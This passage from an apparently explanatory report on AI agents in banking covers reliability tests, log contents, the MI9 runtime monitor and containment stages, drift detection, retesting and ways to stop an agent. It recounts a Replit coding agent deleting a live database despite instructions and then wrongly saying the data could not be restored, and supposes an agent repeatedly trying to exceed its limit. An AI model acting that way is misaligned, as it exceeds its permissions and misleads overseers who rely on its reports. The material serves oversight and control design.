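| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 0.77–1.00 |

The overall score averages the first three measures and ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. However, the two scales aren't directly comparable, and part of the consistency score, consistency of outcome, can be high for an agent that usually fails. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it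 always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80 on this measure, higher than the 0.69 scored by an agent that was right 66.5% of the time.

The agents chose similar actions each time but varied the order, which matters to banks because a sanctions check is much less useful after a payment than before it. They coped well with broken tools but often did worse when the researchers reworded a request, which is also a concern for banks because customers constantly word requests differently. The newest models broke fewer safety rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. These safety results come from 26 tasks, and a language model judged what counted as a violation.

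Later tests of newer models give different estimates of how large the problem is. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs and completed 17.6% of the tasks on all 20. If Opus 5's failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, it would have completed about 0.03% of them on every attempt (0.665²⁰). Its failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, so a bank can run each kind of case many times, find the kinds its agent handles dependably, and limit the agent to those.

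On simpler questions, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. But when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the success rate fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so a bank should test performance on scanned documents separately.

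Other results suggest that the strongest models have become fairly consistent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tested long sequences of software requests, the leading models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when all five runs had to succeed. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tested the diagnosis of software faults, a stronger model solved 7–8% of cases only some of the time, compared with 32–36% for a weaker model.

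A model that can solve more tasks may solve fewer of them consistently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on only 9. A bank that acts on the agent's first answer would usually prefer GPT-6 Astra's record.

None of these tests covers lending or money-laundering decisions, but they show that a bank can't judge an agent from one run per case. Sarkar's two conflicting runs on UK conduct rules also suggested this.

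### What a log must hold

After launch, the log is the bank's main evidence of what the system did. Suppose the card agent from Section 3 has already cut the bakery's limit twice, from £10,000 to £8,100. With a limit on the yearly total in place, the entry for its third attempt might look like this:

```
run         CL-2026-11-04-0317, step 6
time        2026-11-04 09:14:22 UTC
started by  monthly schedule
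versions    agent 2.4, prompt 17, model build 2026-10-12
request     cut limit on account 4471 from £8,100 to £7,290
evidence    account record (step 2), credit score (step 3)
checks      this cut: 10.0%, maximum 10%, pass
            12-month total: 27.1%, maximum 25%, FAIL
approval    none
decision    blocked by rule CL-07, version 3
result      limit still £8,100, case 88120 sent to card risk team
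```

The entry covers most of what Szpruch and colleagues want recorded at each step, including the versions in use, the value and threshold of each check, and any approval. They also want the log to include actions the agent attempted but didn't complete. If this log held only completed cuts, the bank wouldn't notice the agent repeatedly attempting to exceed its limit.

The evidence line should link to stored copies of what the tools returned, as with the records behind a loan refusal. The gate and the tools should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it, because an agent's own account of its work isn't a reliable record, as Huyut's simulated bank showed.

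Monitoring staff then need thresholds for acting on the logged data. The card agent's scope limit suspends it if staff reverse more than 2% of its cuts in a week. If the normal reversal rate is 1% and the agent makes 100 cuts a week, the rate would exceed 2% by chance about one week in twelve. With 1,000 cuts, this would almost never happen. A small system therefore needs a longer period or a higher threshold. It also needs separate alarms for rare but serious events, which an average can hide. The OCC's framework for examiners covers both, according to Morrison Foerster.

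### MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system that monitors an agent's log while the agent is working. They did the work in Barclays' model risk department, but the views are their own. MI9 has six parts:

- An index rates how far the agent plans, adapts and remembers, which determines how closely to monitor it.
- A standard log format covers the agent's plans and use of memory, its actions, and its messages to people and other agents.
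- A permission monitor reconsiders what the agent may do when its goal changes.
- A rule engine checks sequences of steps, such as whether a manager approved a bank transfer within 60 seconds.
- A drift detector compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour on the same goal.
- A containment system restricts the agent in four stages.

The index leaves out how much harm a failure would do, although Wang and colleagues suggest considering business impact when choosing a containment stage. The index would therefore assign light monitoring to the invoice-paying program from Section 3, which averaging also rated too low.

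The transfer rule's 60 seconds begin when the agent calls the transfer tool, so unless other software holds the money until the manager approves, the alert comes after the payment has gone. The rule engine can also miss a violation if a log entry arrives too late. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider halting legitimate work worse than occasionally missing a violation. That may be right for office tasks, but for payments it can't reverse, a bank should risk halting legitimate ones rather than miss a violation.

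In its developers' evaluation, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 invented scenarios, while two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. But MI9 blocked only about 58% of attempted violations as they happened, so even a very good monitor can't replace a gate that stops an action before it happens.

The 99.81% figure is also weak evidence about live systems. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results, so the tests may include only the kinds of violation those models could recognise. Real logs also have gaps, because some agent software reveals only the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave MI9 with blind spots, and they call for tests in live systems.

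### Orchestration drift

As Section 4 explained, fixed rules can't prevent all orchestration drift, because the pattern of an agent's steps can change while every step stays allowed. Suppose that in January the loan agent looked for a matching invoice in 40% of cases with a large deposit, but in June it did so in only 10%. If no rule requires the search, every run passes the rule checks, even though the bank is approving more loans based on unexplained deposits.

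MI9 measures such changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of frequencies, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

It is 0 when the two patterns are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. Here *P* is 40% searched and 60% not searched, *Q* is 10% and 90%, and *M* is 25% and 75%. The result is about 0.09. Whether that is high depends on how much the figure normally varies from month to month.

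Counting how often each step occurs does not reveal a change in the order of steps. If the agent switches to drafting the offer before calculating affordability, the counts stay the same. The bank can detect this change by counting pairs of consecutive steps, but it needs more data to distinguish drift from ordinary variation because the order already varies a lot between runs.

The divergence also doesn't show what caused it. The agent may have changed, or customers may have started sending clearer statements that make the search unnecessary. To tell the two apart, the bank can run the same 200 past cases every week. If the pattern changes on those cases, the system has changed, but if it changes only in live work, the customers or their documents probably have.

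### When to test again

Szpruch and colleagues list changes that should trigger new tests. The retests in the second column are suggestions for the bakery's bank.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The language model | Every module that uses it, then the whole process |
| A prompt, memory or source of information | That module and any that use its output |
| A tool or its data format | Calls to that tool, including failed ones |
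| A new action or higher limit | The risk tier, then the whole process |
| Drift, an incident or a near miss | Similar past cases, with the new one added to the test set |

An outside provider's model update is the hardest change to control, because the bank may not get to choose when it happens. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while preparing their test this summer. Before they could evaluate the model, Google retired it, less than six months after its release, and sent its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank's contract should therefore guarantee both notice of changes and a period when the old and new versions are available.

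During that period, the bank can run both versions on the same cases. Suppose each version gets 20 of 1,000 loan files wrong, but both get only five of the same files wrong. The error rate hasn't changed, yet the new version makes 15 mistakes that the old one didn't. If most of those 15 are refusals of seasonal businesses, the bank has a reason to delay the update.

Both versions need several runs, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, one agent using the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs of the same cases. A bank that changed its model between the first and third runs might have credited the change with a 14-point gain.

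### Four ways to stop an agent

| Action | What continues | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one permission, such as payments | All other work | The agent may use another route or promise customers something it can no longer do |
| Switch to read-only | Research and drafts for staff | Staff may rely on faulty drafts |
| Hand cases to staff | The service, but more slowly | Staff may lack time or not know what the agent has already done |
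| Shut down completely | Only what the bank can do without the agent | Work stops halfway |

If the bank knows the cause of a problem, it can choose the narrowest action that stops the harm. For example, when the card agent miscalculates limit reductions, withdrawing its permission to change limits is enough. If the bank doesn't know the cause, it should start with read-only access or a shutdown and restore permissions as it rules out explanations.

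MI9 contains an agent more gradually, in four stages. It adds human checks, then blocks new plans, then withdraws tools, and finally moves the agent into an isolated environment where tools return realistic but false responses. Isolation lets investigators watch a faulty agent safely only if the agent can't contact customers. Otherwise, the agent might receive a false "payment sent" response and tell the bakery that its supplier has the money.

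Staff must be able to stop an agent even if it ignores instructions, so they should revoke its access in the underlying systems rather than tell it to stop. They also have to cancel its queued requests and revoke the access of any agents it started.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit, despite instructions not to, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test version couldn't reach real data.

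Rabanser and colleagues believe their reliability measures could have exposed this weakness before release. That is plausible, but they reached this view after the incident and didn't test Replit's agent. The incident gives banks a reason to have staff practise restoring data themselves, since what the agent reports about which data is recoverable may be wrong.

### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause a loss. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that leaves a position unhedged. Suppose an agent has bought £1 million of shares and is about to make a second trade to protect against a fall in the market. If the bank stops it between the two trades and the shares fall 3%, the bank loses £30,000. A trader or ordinary code must therefore be ready to complete or reverse the position.

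When a bank stops a payment agent, it may not know whether the agent's last payment went through. Suppose the bank cuts off the agent just after the agent has sent an instruction to pay the bakery's flour supplier £4,500. The log contains the request but no reply. If staff assume the payment failed and send it again, the supplier may receive £9,000. To prevent this, the bank should give each payment a unique reference before the first attempt, and its payment system should reject a second instruction with the same reference.

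| State when the agent stops | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| Requested but not sent | Cancel the payment or approve it themselves |
| Sent, result unknown | Look up the reference before doing anything else |
| Paid correctly | Add the missing record |
| Paid wrongly | Ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and correct the accounts with a new entry |

The bank should also test what the agent does when a tool runs but its reply is lost. Rabanser and colleagues' test of broken tools doesn't cover this, because their simulated fault prevents the tool from running. An agent that retries does well in that test, but it could pay a supplier twice if the first payment went through and only the reply was lost.

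### Putting customers right

Reversing the agent's action may not undo the harm. If the card agent wrongly cut the bakery's limit and the card was then declined, restoring the limit doesn't recover the flour order the bakery lost. The bank may also owe the bakery compensation, a refund of fees and a correction to its credit record.

The log helps the bank find affected customers who haven't complained. Suppose a model update on 3 November made the agent misread seasonal income, and staff noticed on 17 November after nine complaints. The bank can search the log for every limit the new version cut in those two weeks and have staff review each one. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, firms that find a recurring problem should consider customers who may have suffered from it without complaining.

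### Can staff still do the work?

A bank can shut down an agent safely only if something else can do its work. The agent described in Section 5 handled 1,000 applications a day at a bank whose staff could review 100. If the bank shut that agent down for five working days, 4,500 applications would be waiting, and staff working alone would need another 45 working days to clear them. A US bank would miss the 30-day deadline for many of them.

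A bank that shuts off its agent could keep its older fixed-step software running for simple loans, leave the rest to staff and stop accepting new applications until they catch up. Staff also lose practice, so a loan officer who has read only an agent's summaries for two years may be slow to assess a full set of accounts, and the people who knew the old process may have left. The bank could run one day each quarter without the agent to measure how many cases staff can handle. It could also time how long it takes to cut off the agent's access, because a faulty agent can lose more money the longer that takes.

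Before restarting the agent, the bank should add the failed cases to its tests and then collect new cases of the same kind. If the agent misread seasonal income, it would have to handle about 300 unrelated seasonal businesses without an error to show that it now fails on fewer than 1 in 100. Until then, it can prepare those files for staff but should not regain permission to change limits.
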